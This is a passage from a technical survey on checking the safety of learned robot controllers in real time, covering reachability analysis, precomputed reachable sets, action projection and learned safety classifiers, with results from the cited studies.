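Shorter steps make this worse. With steps of 10 degrees, the side grows by only about 16% per step, but a full turn takes 36 steps and leaves the side about 200 times too long. As the steps shrink toward zero, the growth over one turn approaches a factor of e^{2π}, or about 535. A smaller time step, the usual remedy for an inaccurate simulation, therefore reduces the approximation error in each step but makes the program re-box more often.

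The effect can occur without a rotating system or a long horizon. Revol studied a small digital filter that computes each new value from the previous two, mainly as 1.8 times the last value minus 0.9 times the one before. In ordinary arithmetic, its output settles at around 14. In interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range, the width of the range grows from 0.1 to 117 after ten steps and 320,000 after twenty. The filter is stable because the two terms largely cancel, but interval arithmetic loses this cancellation. The widths of two ranges add even when the program subtracts one range from the other, so the width more than doubles at every step.

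Programs can reduce wrapping by letting the box turn with the set. Lohner's method does this by choosing new axes at each step. With it, Zhang and Yap needed 85 small boxes to cover the rotating square both at the start and after a full turn, whereas without it the number kept growing. For d state variables, computing the new axes takes a number of operations proportional to d³ at every step. Revol also describes a method for linear systems that takes less computation, in which the program multiplies the matrices for several steps together and boxes the result only once. This works because the product can retain cancellation that would be lost by boxing after each step.

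Nonlinear functions are a second source of growth because an approximation that is good over a narrow set may be poor over a wide one. If a set is slightly too wide at one step, the approximation at the next step is worse, which widens the set further. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) say that reachability tools have had limited success with many dimensions and long horizons because neural networks are strongly nonlinear.

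Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, traced part of this problem to the Taylor polynomial. A Taylor polynomial matches a function at one point, and for some functions, raising its degree does not make it accurate beyond a certain distance from that point. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, that distance is π. On the range from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 has an error of up to 3.46, although the sigmoid only varies between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole range, has an error of at most 0.00044.

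Xie and Alanwar tested Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in the same program, which used polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved, unlike ordinary zonotopes. On two simulated systems with deliberately wide starting sets, the Taylor version's sets blew up at steps 17 and 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev version completed all 100. On a benchmark with a network controller that updates every half second, the researchers enlarged the starting set to 52 times its published width. The Taylor version then lasted 32 control updates, a usable horizon of 16 seconds, and the Chebyshev version lasted 40, or 20 seconds. Doubling the degree of the Taylor polynomial added only one update.

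The improvement applies only in some cases. At the published width, the two versions agreed to eight significant digits, so a robot whose state is known accurately and that plans a second ahead may gain nothing. The remaining limit in their closed-loop tests was the wrapping effect, because their program still put part of its result back into a box at every step. The guarantee covers only the sampled instants of a discrete-time model. To cover the robot's continuous motion, the program would need further bounds on the discretisation error and the motion between samples.

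### Splitting the starting set

A program can also get a tighter result by splitting the starting set into pieces, propagating each one separately and taking the union of the results. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains that this is sound because every possible starting state lies in some piece, and the enclosure for that piece contains every state reachable from it. The union is usually much smaller than a single enclosure computed for the whole set, because the approximations are more accurate over small sets.

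Cutting every dimension in half gives 2ⁿ pieces for n state variables, which is 4 for a point on a plane but 4,096 for a drone with 12. So in practice, the engineer has to choose a few dimensions that matter and cut only those.

A longer horizon calls for more pieces if the result is to stay equally tight. Zhang and Yap derive an upper bound on the number of pieces their program needs, proportional to

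(2w e^{μH} / ε)ⁿ

where w is the width of the starting box, ε the tolerance, H the horizon and μ a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. If they move apart, the horizon appears in an exponent, and the dimension multiplies it. For 12 state variables, a longer horizon that lets trajectories spread 1.5 times as far apart raises the bound by a factor of about 130. This is a worst case, and real systems vary a good deal. In Zhang and Yap's tests with two state variables, one system needed 10 pieces for a horizon of 2 and 56 for a horizon of 4, while another went only from 8 to 11.

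### DiffReach: reachability on a graphics processor

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a program that applies most of these ideas fast enough to use while a robot is planning. It combines Taylor models for the dynamics with CROWN bounds for the networks, and it runs on a graphics processor, which was an RTX 4090 in the paper's tests.

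Ordinary Taylor models suit such hardware badly because the number of terms varies and can become very large. DiffReach therefore keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, a limited set of second-order terms that involve time. The storage then has a fixed size, which grows with the square of the number of state variables. For the networks, Shen and Chou require the upper and lower CROWN bounds to have the same slope. The output is then a linear function plus an interval, which is a linear Taylor model, so the program can pass it straight to the next step. Some earlier tools turned the set into a box before bounding the network, and so lost the links between variables at every control update.

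In a test with 128 random starting sets and a horizon of ten steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN to all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly looser. DiffReach was slightly slower than the interval-based immrax, but its sets were far tighter. In the worst setting, immrax returned sets of infinite size in 95% of cases.

For the tests with more dimensions, Shen and Chou simulated a single drone with 12 state variables and a group of six drones with 72, joined by spring-like forces. The horizon was 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, or two seconds of flight. DiffReach took 0.140 seconds for the single drone and 0.198 seconds for the group, so six times as many variables took 41% more time. Simulating 100,000 random starting states for comparison took 0.26 seconds for the single drone and 2.25 seconds for the group, and gave no guarantee. For the six drones, the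 computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the sampled ones. They exceed the true sets by at most that much, because random samples can miss extreme states but cannot fall outside the true set.

These times are impressive for 72 dimensions but long for an online check. A robot that replans every 200 milliseconds would have 60 milliseconds left for everything else after checking the single drone's motion, and about 2 milliseconds after checking the group's. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, a 50-millisecond limit allows about 0.7 seconds of flight for one drone and 0.5 seconds for six. Guaranteeing a deadline would also require worst-case bounds, which the published times do not provide.

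The program offers two ways to spend extra time on a tighter result. In one comparison, the basic method took 2.1 milliseconds:

| Method | Volume of the set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 91.94 | 2.1 ms |
| Split into 8 pieces | 27.56 | 4.8 ms |
| 20 rounds of gradient refinement | 18.18 | 108.4 ms |

Splitting removes 70% of the volume. It takes little more than twice as long as the basic method because the graphics processor handles the eight pieces together. Gradient refinement relies on DiffReach being differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in its inputs would alter the size of the set. Refinement gives the smallest set but takes about 50 times as long as the basic method. Shen and Chou's planner uses it to adjust the best candidate plan until the plan's reachable set shrinks. A check that may only accept or reject a finished plan could not make such adjustments.

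Splitting does not always pay so well. For a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the basic method took 53 milliseconds over 100 steps and put the position of the hand in a region 1.75 times as wide as the sampled one in one direction and 1.96 times in the other. With 512 pieces, the factors fell to 1.53 and 1.44, but the time rose to 385 milliseconds. (The unsplit calculation was faster than for the 12-variable drone, so the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to run time.)

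Shen and Chou then lengthened the horizon for the single drone up to fivefold. For a network that predicted the drone's motion in discrete steps, the median volume rose from 1.32 times the sampled volume to 1.89 times. For the continuous-time equations with a network controller, it rose from 1.86 times to 18.6 times. The comparison is not quite fair, because the discrete model contains only the drone's three position coordinates, while the continuous one contains all 12 variables and has to track the drone's rotation.

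Those medians also leave out the worst cases. In the continuous-time tests, 42% of trajectories ended with a set of unbounded size. Halving the ranges of the three angles that describe the drone's tilt and heading split the starting set into eight pieces. This reduced the unbounded share to 24% and the median at the longest horizon from 18.6 to 6.2. An unbounded set touches every obstacle, so an online check would reject the plan. Even after splitting, the check would reject about a quarter of these long trajectories whether or not they were dangerous.

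Another remedy is to train networks that are easier to bound. Shen and Chou added a training penalty that grows with the width of the computed sets. The resulting networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, and their reachable sets were much tighter. Engineers can do this for a small tracking controller or dynamics model, but it is of little use for a large policy they receive already trained.

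On a real Kuka arm pushing a T-shaped block, the planner ran about ten times a second, or five with gradient refinement. It tried many action sequences and penalized those whose reachable sets violated a constraint. It could still choose a sequence that violated the constraint if every alternative were worse, so a safety check would have to add a final test that rejects such a plan.

DiffReach's guarantee applies only to the dynamics model it is given. For the pushing task, that model was a network trained on simulator data. The computed sets contain every outcome the network predicts from the allowed starting states, but a real block may slide differently. Shen and Chou acknowledge this and suggest enlarging the sets by a measured bound on the model's error. They also say that contact between objects remains difficult, because forces change abruptly when objects touch and their method is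 designed mainly for smooth dynamics.

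## Making reachability analysis meet a deadline

DiffReach's times were measured on a fast desktop graphics card, but most robots carry a weaker computer. Engineers have made formal checks meet deadlines by starting with a coarse answer and refining it while time remains, by computing most of the reachable sets before the robot moves, by searching for a nearby safe action when the proposed one fails, and by adjusting the settings of a full verification tool until it runs fast enough. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually less precision or less freedom of movement.

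### Refining a coarse answer

An anytime algorithm produces a rough answer early and improves it for as long as it runs. In reachability analysis, the program first covers the horizon in a few long steps, which gives a loose over-approximation almost at once. It then repeats the analysis with steps half as long to get a tighter one. The over-approximation from each finished pass is sound, so even a coarse one is enough to accept the plan if it touches no obstacle. If it touches an obstacle, a finer pass may still clear the plan.

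In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues used this method on their one-tenth-scale racing car. The check looks 1.0 second ahead and has 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period to run. They chose the horizon by measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. The first pass uses ten boxes, each covering a tenth of a second. The second uses 20, and a seventh would use 640. The program compares each box with the walls and obstacles as soon as that box is computed, so it can abandon a pass at the first contact and begin a finer one.

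Because computing time doubles with each pass, a pass takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. Suppose the passes take 1, 2 and 4 milliseconds and the budget is 5. A program that starts another pass whenever any time is left will start the third with 2 milliseconds remaining and finish at 7. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes this fault in a robot swarm with a budget of 5 milliseconds, where the measured worst case was far longer. The researchers then fitted an exponential curve to the computing time, which can be used to predict how long the next pass will take. Musau and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their program estimates that the next pass will take twice as long as the last, adds a margin, and stops if the total exceeds the time left. This can leave half the budget unused, but it keeps overruns rare.

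Four learned controllers drove the car. Two had learned to imitate a program that follows the middle of the track. One of these steered from camera images and had about 1.6 million parameters, while the other used nine laser range readings and had fewer than 5,000. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning. The one labelled SAC was a small network, and the one labelled ARS was a single matrix that multiplied 271 laser readings. All four had trained for a speed of 1.0 m/s on a track without obstacles. They controlled only the steering, and a separate program held the speed constant. After a rejection, a fallback controller that steers toward open gaps took over, and it handed back control only after 25 consecutive safe verdicts, or 1.25 seconds.

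In simulation, the car collided in 93 of 1,440 runs (6.5%). Each run lasted up to a minute, and the runs covered 48 combinations of settings, some with six randomly placed traffic cones. Of the collisions, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s under the two imitation controllers, because the one-second horizon was too short for the simulated car, whose tyres had different friction from the real ones. Musau and colleagues eliminated these collisions by lengthening the horizon, but kept it at one second in their main results so that simulation and hardware would be comparable. They do not explain the other 40 collisions separately. They acknowledge that nobody had verified the fallback controller, so the car could enter an inevitable collision state even if every reachable set was correct.

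The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but this is limited evidence of safety. The track had walls but no cones, the car never went faster than 1.0 m/s, and 80 runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of about 3.7%. Most importantly, the learned controllers did little of the driving. The table shows the percentage of time each of them was in control, in simulation with cones and on the real car with the 25-millisecond budget.

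| Controller | Simulated, 0.5 m/s | Simulated, 1.0 m/s | Simulated, 1.5 m/s | Real, 0.5 m/s | Real, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, camera | 78 | 54 | 38 | 12 | 10 |
| Imitation, laser | 83 | 61 | 33 | 24 | 14 |
| SAC | 43 | 13 | 9 | 26 | 10 |
| ARS | 67 | 46 | 27 | 21 | 24 |

The hardware runs therefore tested the gap-following fallback more than they tested the learned controllers.

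Much of this comes from the program's assumption, which makes the check fast, that the car will hold its current steering angle and throttle for the whole second, although the network will issue 20 commands in that time. At 1.0 m/s, the predicted path is an arc one metre long. Most of the real track was less than a metre wide, so in a bend the arc often ran into a wall that the network would have steered away from. The assumption did less harm in simulation, where the track was at least two metres wide. Every rejection also kept the learned controller from driving for at least 1.25 seconds.

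The obvious improvement is to predict the network's later commands too, as closed-loop reachability does. That requires predicting the sensor readings in every state the car might reach, which is hard for laser readings. For the camera network, it would mean bounding the images the camera might capture from each possible position. Musau and colleagues leave this to future work.

The fixed-action assumption also leaves the guarantee incomplete. If the obstacles are stationary, braking with the wheels held at the same angle would be a verified fallback, provided the car could stop within what remained of the last one-second arc verified as clear. But the gap-following controller steers the car onto a different path, which the system has not checked.

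The checks usually finished on time. On the car's small onboard computer, checks with a 25-millisecond budget took 9 to 11 milliseconds on average and overran in at most 0.07% of cases, or about once every 70 seconds. With a 10-millisecond budget, overruns rose to between 0.5% and 1.7%, or as often as once every three seconds. The low average does not show that the computer had time to spare, because when the car was near a wall, the program kept abandoning passes early until it reached the smallest allowed step size, then stopped. The learned controllers also ran on a separate computer, so the check did not compete with them for processor time.

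### Computing the sets before the robot moves

A program can do most of the work in advance if the robot keeps to a family of plans that a few numbers describe. For a wheeled robot, these could be a speed and a turning rate. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, call their version of this idea reachability-based trajectory design. Before the robot runs, the engineer does three things:

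1. Choose a simple model that turns each set of parameters k into a plan, and make every plan include a fail-safe manoeuvre such as a stop.
2. Use a more detailed model to bound how far the real robot can stray from such a plan.
3. Compute one reachable set for the whole family, including that error, and record which values of k lead to which places.

The robot then repeats a shorter procedure in every replanning period:

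1. Sense the obstacles and represent their edges by a finite list of points, with a buffer, so that no part of the robot can slip between two points.
2. For each point, rule out every k that could bring the robot there.
3. Search the remaining values of k for the plan that best serves the task.
4. If the search finds nothing in time, carry out the stop at the end of the previous plan.

In symbols, if R_k is the part of the reachable set that belongs to plan k, the robot must avoid the parameters

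K_unsafe = { k : R_k ∩ Λ ≠ ∅ }

This removes the bottleneck in ordinary set propagation, where each step has to wait for the one before. All the sets already exist, so a parallel processor can compare them all with the obstacles at once. Kousik and colleagues ran the method on a two-wheeled Segway robot at up to 1.25 m/s, replanning every 0.5 seconds, and on a small car at 1.5 m/s, replanning every 0.375 seconds. Both drove safely among randomly placed boxes. The proof covers only stationary obstacles.

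An arm is harder, because its reachable set has too many dimensions to compute in one piece. Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*, solve this by treating each joint separately and assembling the arm afterwards. They call the method ARMTD. Every plan lasts one second, and each joint's speed follows the same pattern:

speed(t) = v + kt for the first half-second, then a steady fall to zero

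Here v is the joint's initial speed, and k is the acceleration that the planner chooses. A joint that starts at 0.4 radians per second with k = 0.1 reaches 0.45 radians per second after half a second, then brakes, turning about 19 degrees in all. If the planner finds a new plan within the first half-second, the arm switches to it instead of braking.

The program computes in advance the reachable angles of a single joint for 400 narrow ranges of starting speed, in time intervals of 10 milliseconds. At run time, it picks the set that matches each joint's speed and rotates that set to the joint's current angle. It then works along the arm, since the position of the forearm depends on the shoulder as well as the elbow. The result encloses the space that every link could occupy during each interval, as a function of the six values of k. A graphics processor does this in 10 to 20 milliseconds and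 takes about as long again to turn 20 obstacles into constraints. The search for a good plan uses most of the remaining time, taking 100 to 200 milliseconds when it succeeds.

Holmes and colleagues simulated 100 scenes with 4 to 40 boxes. Using ARMTD, the arm reached its goal in 84 scenes, stopped safely in the other 16 and never collided. CHOMP, a widely used planner that penalizes collisions rather than strictly forbidding them, reached 82 goals and produced colliding plans in the other 18 scenes. The comparison slightly favors ARMTD, because the researchers used CHOMP's default settings and a separate collision checker would normally stop its colliding plans from running. ARMTD also avoided collisions in seven harder tasks, such as reaching through a small window. It finished none of these tasks when a simple straight-line planner supplied its intermediate targets, and five when a better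 route planner did.

Those unfinished tasks show how precomputation limits the robot, which can use only the plans in the family. Holmes and colleagues kept the range of k small so that the sets would stay tight. For a joint turning at 0.4 radians per second, the planner could choose accelerations of at most 0.13 radians per second squared, about an eighth of the joint's stated limit. The proof also assumes that the arm follows its plan exactly. Holmes and colleagues note that existing controllers track such plans to within about 0.01 radians, and that the method could be extended to allow for this error. An error of that size in one joint moves the end of a one-metre arm by a centimetre.

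ARMTD does not involve a learned controller, and a learned controller's output may not fit ARMTD's plan format. A diffusion policy that returns 16 separate actions, for example, does not normally produce a plan with one acceleration per joint. One solution is to train the network to output the plan's parameters, k, directly. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) explains that the reachability-based trajectory safeguard does this for reinforcement learning. If the precomputed sets show that the proposed plan might collide, the safeguard samples other parameters at random until it finds a safe choice.

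### Correcting an unsafe action

Random sampling is quick when safe actions are common, but Kochdumper and colleagues note that it often finds none when actions have many dimensions. They instead use optimisation to find the safe action closest to the one the network proposed, a method they call action projection. This takes longer than only checking whether the proposed action is safe, but it gives the robot a safe action to execute, so the robot may still finish its task.

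The cart from the earlier examples shows how it works. It starts within 2 centimetres of zero, and there is a wall at 60 centimetres. Suppose the controller can choose any speed from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, written as 1 + 0.5α with α between −1 and 1, and the actual speed may differ from the choice by 0.1 m/s. After half a second, the position in metres is

0.5 + 0.25α + 0.02β₁ + 0.05β₂

The controller chooses α. The terms β₁ and β₂ represent the uncertain start and the speed error, so the plan must be safe for all values of both between −1 and 1. In the worst case both are 1, and the cart stays clear of the wall only if 0.57 + 0.25α < 0.6, which means α < 0.12. If the network outputs 1.3 m/s, a plain check rejects it, while projection lowers the speed to just under 1.06 m/s and the cart keeps moving.

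For a robot with nonlinear dynamics, the position also depends on products such as α₁α₂. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore use polynomial zonotopes, the curved sets that also appear in Xie and Alanwar's work. These keep the same α in the description of the action and in the description of where it leads. The program computes one reachable set for all allowed actions and then solves

minimise ‖α − α_a‖²  so that the robot avoids Λ for every β

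where α_a is the network's proposal.

Obstacles make this problem hard to solve. To avoid a box, the robot has to stay beyond at least one of its sides, and the solver must decide which. With many obstacles and time steps, these either-or decisions multiply, and in the worst case the solving time grows very steeply. The average times in three experiments show how much the situation matters:

| System | Horizon | Replanning period | Average solving time |
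|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in a vertical plane, simulated | 0.5 s | 20 ms | 4 ms |
| Car in traffic, simulated | 0.8 s | 400 ms | 43 ms |
| One-tenth-scale car, real | 2 s | As soon as the last solution is ready | 140 ms |

The drone's safe region had no obstacles in the middle, so the solver's problem involved no either-or choices. The real car used its own, slower processor and, at its top speed of 0.5 m/s, travelled 7 centimetres during an average calculation. None of these figures is a worst case, and for this kind of problem the slowest run may take much longer than average.

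A longer planning horizon lets the program find a way round an obstacle earlier, but it adds sets to compare and decisions to make, so each new plan takes longer. Replanning more often lets the robot react sooner when something moves, but it leaves the solver less time, which usually means a shorter horizon or a rougher approximation. Kochdumper and colleagues leave this choice to the engineer and offer several ways to reduce the computation. Merging similar constraints cut the average computation time in traffic scenarios from 43 to 35 milliseconds, with one fewer journey completed in 2,000. Replacing the curved sets with ordinary zonotopes makes the problem linear and much faster to solve, but rules out some safe actions.

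The reachable sets were also computed in advance for different regions of the state space. The drone needed 256 sets and the real car only five. A car moves the same way regardless of its position and heading, so the same sets work for all positions and headings. For robots without such symmetries, the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

In the 2,000 traffic scenarios, the network alone caused ten collisions. With projection there were none, and the car reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios instead of 1,907. The real car hit an obstacle without projection, but drove around it and reached its goal when projection was used. In the drone test, Kochdumper and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty for leaving the safe region. That network still left the region, but the networks whose actions the program corrected did not.

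They compared their method, projection, with the trajectory safeguard by having the same network fly a simulated drone through 100 tunnels. Both methods intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 decisions (88%). Projection changed the commanded speed by 1.13 m/s on average, about 7% less than the safeguard's 1.22 m/s. With so many corrections, the network's outputs were rough suggestions at most, and even a much better correction method could hardly have changed that.

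Projection has two further drawbacks. The program has to bound the approximation error over all the actions the robot could take, so the bound is looser than it would be for a single action. The network's output must also have the form the program uses, which for the real car was one pair of commands for the first second and another pair for the next. The basic guarantee ends at the horizon, so Kochdumper and colleagues recommend adding a separate fail-safe planner or making every plan end in a stop.

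### Running a neural-network tool in the loop

Verification tools for neural networks can predict how a controller will respond at every future step, so they don't have to assume that its action stays fixed. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tested whether one such tool, POLAR-Express, was fast enough to use while a robot drives. They simulated a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s, on a laptop. Its neural network had learned to turn left from 100 demonstrations with no obstacles. Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express predicted where the robot could go under the network's control, and if this reachable set touched an obstacle, a simpler controller steered the robot around the obstacle.

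The set-up suited POLAR-Express unusually well because the network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and took in only the robot's position and heading. The tool could compute these inputs from its own predictions, without having to predict camera or laser scanner readings. POLAR-Express propagates Taylor models through both the network and the robot's dynamics. It also postpones evaluating the error intervals until the end, which reduces the wrapping effect.

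Even so, the tool barely met the deadline. With ten prediction steps, its average time stayed under 0.2 seconds for polynomials up to degree 3. With 15 steps at the default degree of 2, a check took 0.26 seconds, which was too long. Yang and colleagues also found that longer predictions made the robot more cautious. Going from 10 to 30 steps raised the avoidance controller's share of the driving from 27% to 32% and the total task time from 78 seconds to about 89. Some of that caution came from seeing obstacles earlier, and some from looser reachable sets.

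POLAR-Express is fast for a tool of this kind. In tests reported in *POLAR-Express* (2023), it verified a car-following benchmark with six state variables in under three seconds, while an older tool, Verisig 2.0, took 33 minutes. But a few seconds is a long time for a moving robot, and more precise settings take longer. An example in *POLAR-Express*, a short guide to the tool by Yang, Zhan and colleagues, took 11 seconds to run with two state variables, 35 steps and polynomials of degree 6.

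The safety checks on the Turtlebot also covered less than a formal proof normally would. Each started from a single estimated state, and the model contained no disturbance, so the true reachable set was a single path. An ordinary simulation would have found nearly the same path in a fraction of the time. Uncertainty about the starting state, or about whether the robot will move exactly as commanded, justifies the extra computing time of a reachability tool. Yang and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work, and including it would probably make the sets looser and the deadline harder to meet. They also assume without proof that the avoidance controller is safe.

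### When the check runs out of time

A check that doesn't finish by its deadline counts as a rejection, so the robot continues with its last verified trajectory. How much of the unfinished work it can still use depends on the method. An anytime check loses only the pass in progress. A step-by-step tool that stops after seven of ten steps has proved only those seven safe. That partial result helps only if the robot has a fallback that begins within those seven steps and that another check has already verified.

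Optimisation is less affected by an interruption. Holmes and colleagues prove that any plan satisfying their constraints is collision-free, even if it is not optimal. If the solver has found such a plan when time runs out, the robot can execute it and lose only some efficiency.

Kochdumper and colleagues recommend reserving a fixed computing time for the check, because it has to start from the states the robot could occupy when the result is due. Reserving more time makes an overrun less likely but enlarges the starting set, which makes the result more conservative.

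The Turtlebot's switching rule instead used the most recent reachable set, and with 30 steps the robot received new sets less often. Until the next set arrived, the network kept driving on an old approval that included no verified stop. A safer rule would hand control to the avoidance controller as soon as a result was late. The program that sends commands to the motors should enforce this rule with its own timer, because a hung check cannot report that it is late.

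Frequent overruns would then be safe, but they would often take control away from the network. Suppose the racing car treated each overrun as a rejection and waited for 25 safe verdicts before returning control to the network. At the highest overrun rate with the 10-millisecond budget, if overruns were independent, they alone would keep the network from driving about 35% of the time. With the 25-millisecond budget, the figure would be under 2%.

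## Learned safety classifiers and safety value functions

A reachability tool must repeat all or part of its set computation for every new plan. With a learned safety classifier, most of the computation happens before the robot runs, when the slow oracle labels the training examples. The meaning of the network's output depends on what the oracle checked, and the term "safety classifier" is used for several quite different networks.

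### From a slow oracle to a fast predictor

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, describe the procedure for systems whose equations of motion can switch abruptly, such as a car whose cruise controller changes between accelerating and braking. They classify states, but the same steps work for pairs of a state and a plan:

1. Sample states, or states and plans, from the range that the robot may encounter.
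2. Run the oracle on each sample and record whether the robot could reach the unsafe set within the horizon T.
3. Train a network F on these labels, so that it returns a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe).
4. Choose a threshold θ and measure the errors on fresh samples.
5. On the robot, compute F for the current input and reject if F ≥ θ.

Lowering θ reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. If the model allows only one future from each state, the oracle can label the state by running an ordinary simulation. Otherwise the oracle has to cover every possible future, and Phan and colleagues did this with dReal, a program that tries to prove statements about nonlinear equations.

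Sampling may yield few unsafe examples, so Phan and colleagues also ran the equations backwards from unsafe states to produce as many as the training needed. They could also draw states in proportion to how often the system visits them in normal operation. This changed the measured accuracy, which holds only for the mix of states in the test. For an engine controller, accuracy was 96.7% on states drawn uniformly, but 100% when they added typical states to the training set and tested only on typical states. For the cruise controller, it fell from 99.95% to 99.1%.

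The networks were small, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and classified a state in about a millisecond. On six simulated systems, the best classifiers were correct for 99.25% to 99.98% of test states. The harder systems needed far more training data. For a helicopter model, accuracy rose from 98.5% with 20,000 samples to 99.9% with a million.

False accepts made up between 0% and 0.33% of all test states. That total includes safe states, so the classifiers missed a higher share of the unsafe states. If one test state in ten were unsafe, a rate of 0.33% would mean the classifier missed 3.3% of the unsafe ones.

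To reduce false accepts, Phan and colleagues used a program to search for states where the network wrongly predicted safety, then retrained the network on them. For three systems, five to ten rounds eliminated the false accepts but slightly increased false rejects. For the engine controller, 150 rounds only reduced the false-accept rate from 0.33% to 0.15%. Even finding no false accepts in 10,000 test states does not rule out a rate of 0.03%. At that rate, a robot that checks five plans a second would falsely accept one about every 11 minutes.

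### Neural predictive monitoring

In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) add a rule that flags predictions likely to be wrong. It uses conformal prediction, which compares each new prediction with held-out examples. They labelled 20,000 states for each of six simulated systems (100,000 for the helicopter), used 70% to train the network and the rest for the flagging rule, and tested both on another 10,000. The table gives the results for the more accurate of their two versions, with each horizon in the model's own time units.

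| System | Variables | Horizon | Accuracy | Predictions flagged | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5 | 99.55% | 5.4% | 1.4 ms |
| Spiking neuron | 2 | 20 | 99.79% | 4.0% | 1.6 ms |
| Triple water tank | 3 | 1 | 99.81% | 4.4% | 2.1 ms |
| Cruise controller | 4 | 10 | 99.88% | 3.6% | 2.0 ms |
| Artificial pancreas | 6 | 240 | 99.64% | 5.0% | 2.1 ms |
| Helicopter | 29 | 5 | 99.43% | 6.1% | 4.0 ms |

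The rule caught every error in five systems and 97% of errors in the helicopter, but most of the predictions it flagged were correct. For the pendulum, the network made about 45 errors in 10,000 predictions, and the rule flagged 537 predictions. If a robot checked five plans a second and rejected every flagged plan, a 5% flag rate would interrupt it about every four seconds.

Bortolussi and colleagues reduced this rate by active learning. They drew a large pool of new states, had the oracle label only those the rule flagged, and retrained both the network and the rule. After one round, the rule flagged between 0.5% and 4.5% of predictions. Adding the same number of randomly chosen states helped much less.

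The oracle, dReal, was far too slow to run online. It took about 0.9 seconds to label each state of the cruise controller and 2.4 seconds for each state of the water tanks. At that speed, 20,000 labels take about 5 hours for the cruise controller and 13 hours for the tanks. The trained monitor was roughly 450 times faster than the oracle for the cruise controller and 1,100 times faster for the tanks.

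dReal may also fail to reach a verdict. It first tries to prove that the system cannot reach the unsafe set from a given state. If that fails, it tries to prove the opposite. Both attempts can fail because dReal solves some problems only to a set precision, and Bortolussi and colleagues then label the state unsafe. Phan and colleagues follow the same policy but never had to use it in their tests, so their accuracy figures do not show how well a classifier learns when many labels are undecided.

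A real robot has only an estimate of its state, so Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti gave the monitor a short history of noisy measurements in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021). They tested one version that made predictions directly from the measurements with a single network, and another that first reconstructed the states with a separate network. The second version was usually more than 99% accurate. The hardest case was a pendulum whose sensor measured only its energy. Reconstruction raised accuracy there from 96.3% to 98.4% and reduced the share of predictions that the monitor flagged from 27% to 10%.

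It is unclear how well these results would carry over to a learned robot controller. All the systems were simulated, and the classifiers evaluated states, which contain fewer numbers than most plans. For an arm with seven joints, a plan of 16 actions contains 112 numbers, almost four times as many as the helicopter's state. Covering that many dimensions with examples would probably take far more than 100,000 labels.

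### How the oracle's caution carries over

Undecided cases are common when the oracle computes over-approximations, because the computed set may touch the unsafe set even when the true set does not. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, treat every such case as a violation. This is prudent, but the network then learns the over-approximated boundary instead of the true one.

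In the example of the cart and the wall at 60 centimetres, a tool that pads its sets by 4 centimetres labels the safe half-second plan unsafe. A network that reproduces the tool's labels perfectly scores 100% in testing but rejects this safe plan every time. The reported accuracy measures agreement with the tool, so it does not count the false rejections the network learns from it.

A longer horizon makes this worse. If the oracle's sets became unbounded, as many did in Shen and Chou's longest drone tests, the classifier would learn to reject long flights even when they were safe.

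A classifier can still be less conservative than an online reachability check, because the oracle has no deadline and can take shorter steps and split the starting set into many more pieces. Some padding is also useful because it absorbs small network errors. If the padding is 4 centimetres and the network misplaces the boundary by 2, the plans it accepts are still safe. But nothing limits the network's error to 2 centimetres, so the padding does not guarantee safety.

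### Four meanings of a safe verdict

Suppose a vehicle is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 3 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 3 m/s². Its controller never brakes, and it proposes to hold this speed for the next second. Four kinds of safety network, each trained without error, would give different results:

- **Plan classifier.** It predicts whether one plan leads to a violation within a fixed horizon. With a horizon of one second, it accepts the plan, because the vehicle ends up 2 metres from the wall.
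- **State classifier for one controller.** It predicts whether a violation will follow if that controller stays in charge. With a horizon of two seconds, it returns "unsafe", because the vehicle would hit the wall after 1.7 seconds. The neural predictive monitors of Cairoli and colleagues belong to this kind, since their models include a fixed control law.
- **Safety value function.** Its sign shows whether any control could still keep the robot safe. The value is positive here, because the vehicle needs only 1.5 metres to stop.
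- **Neural control barrier function.** It limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. With a typical setting, it allows the vehicle to hold its speed for now but requires braking nearer the wall.

All four results are correct, but they justify different actions. The positive value rests on the assumption that something will apply the brakes in time, so it does not show that the controller's plan is safe. The state classifier's "unsafe" label means that another controller should take over, though a collision may still be avoidable.

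### The safety value function

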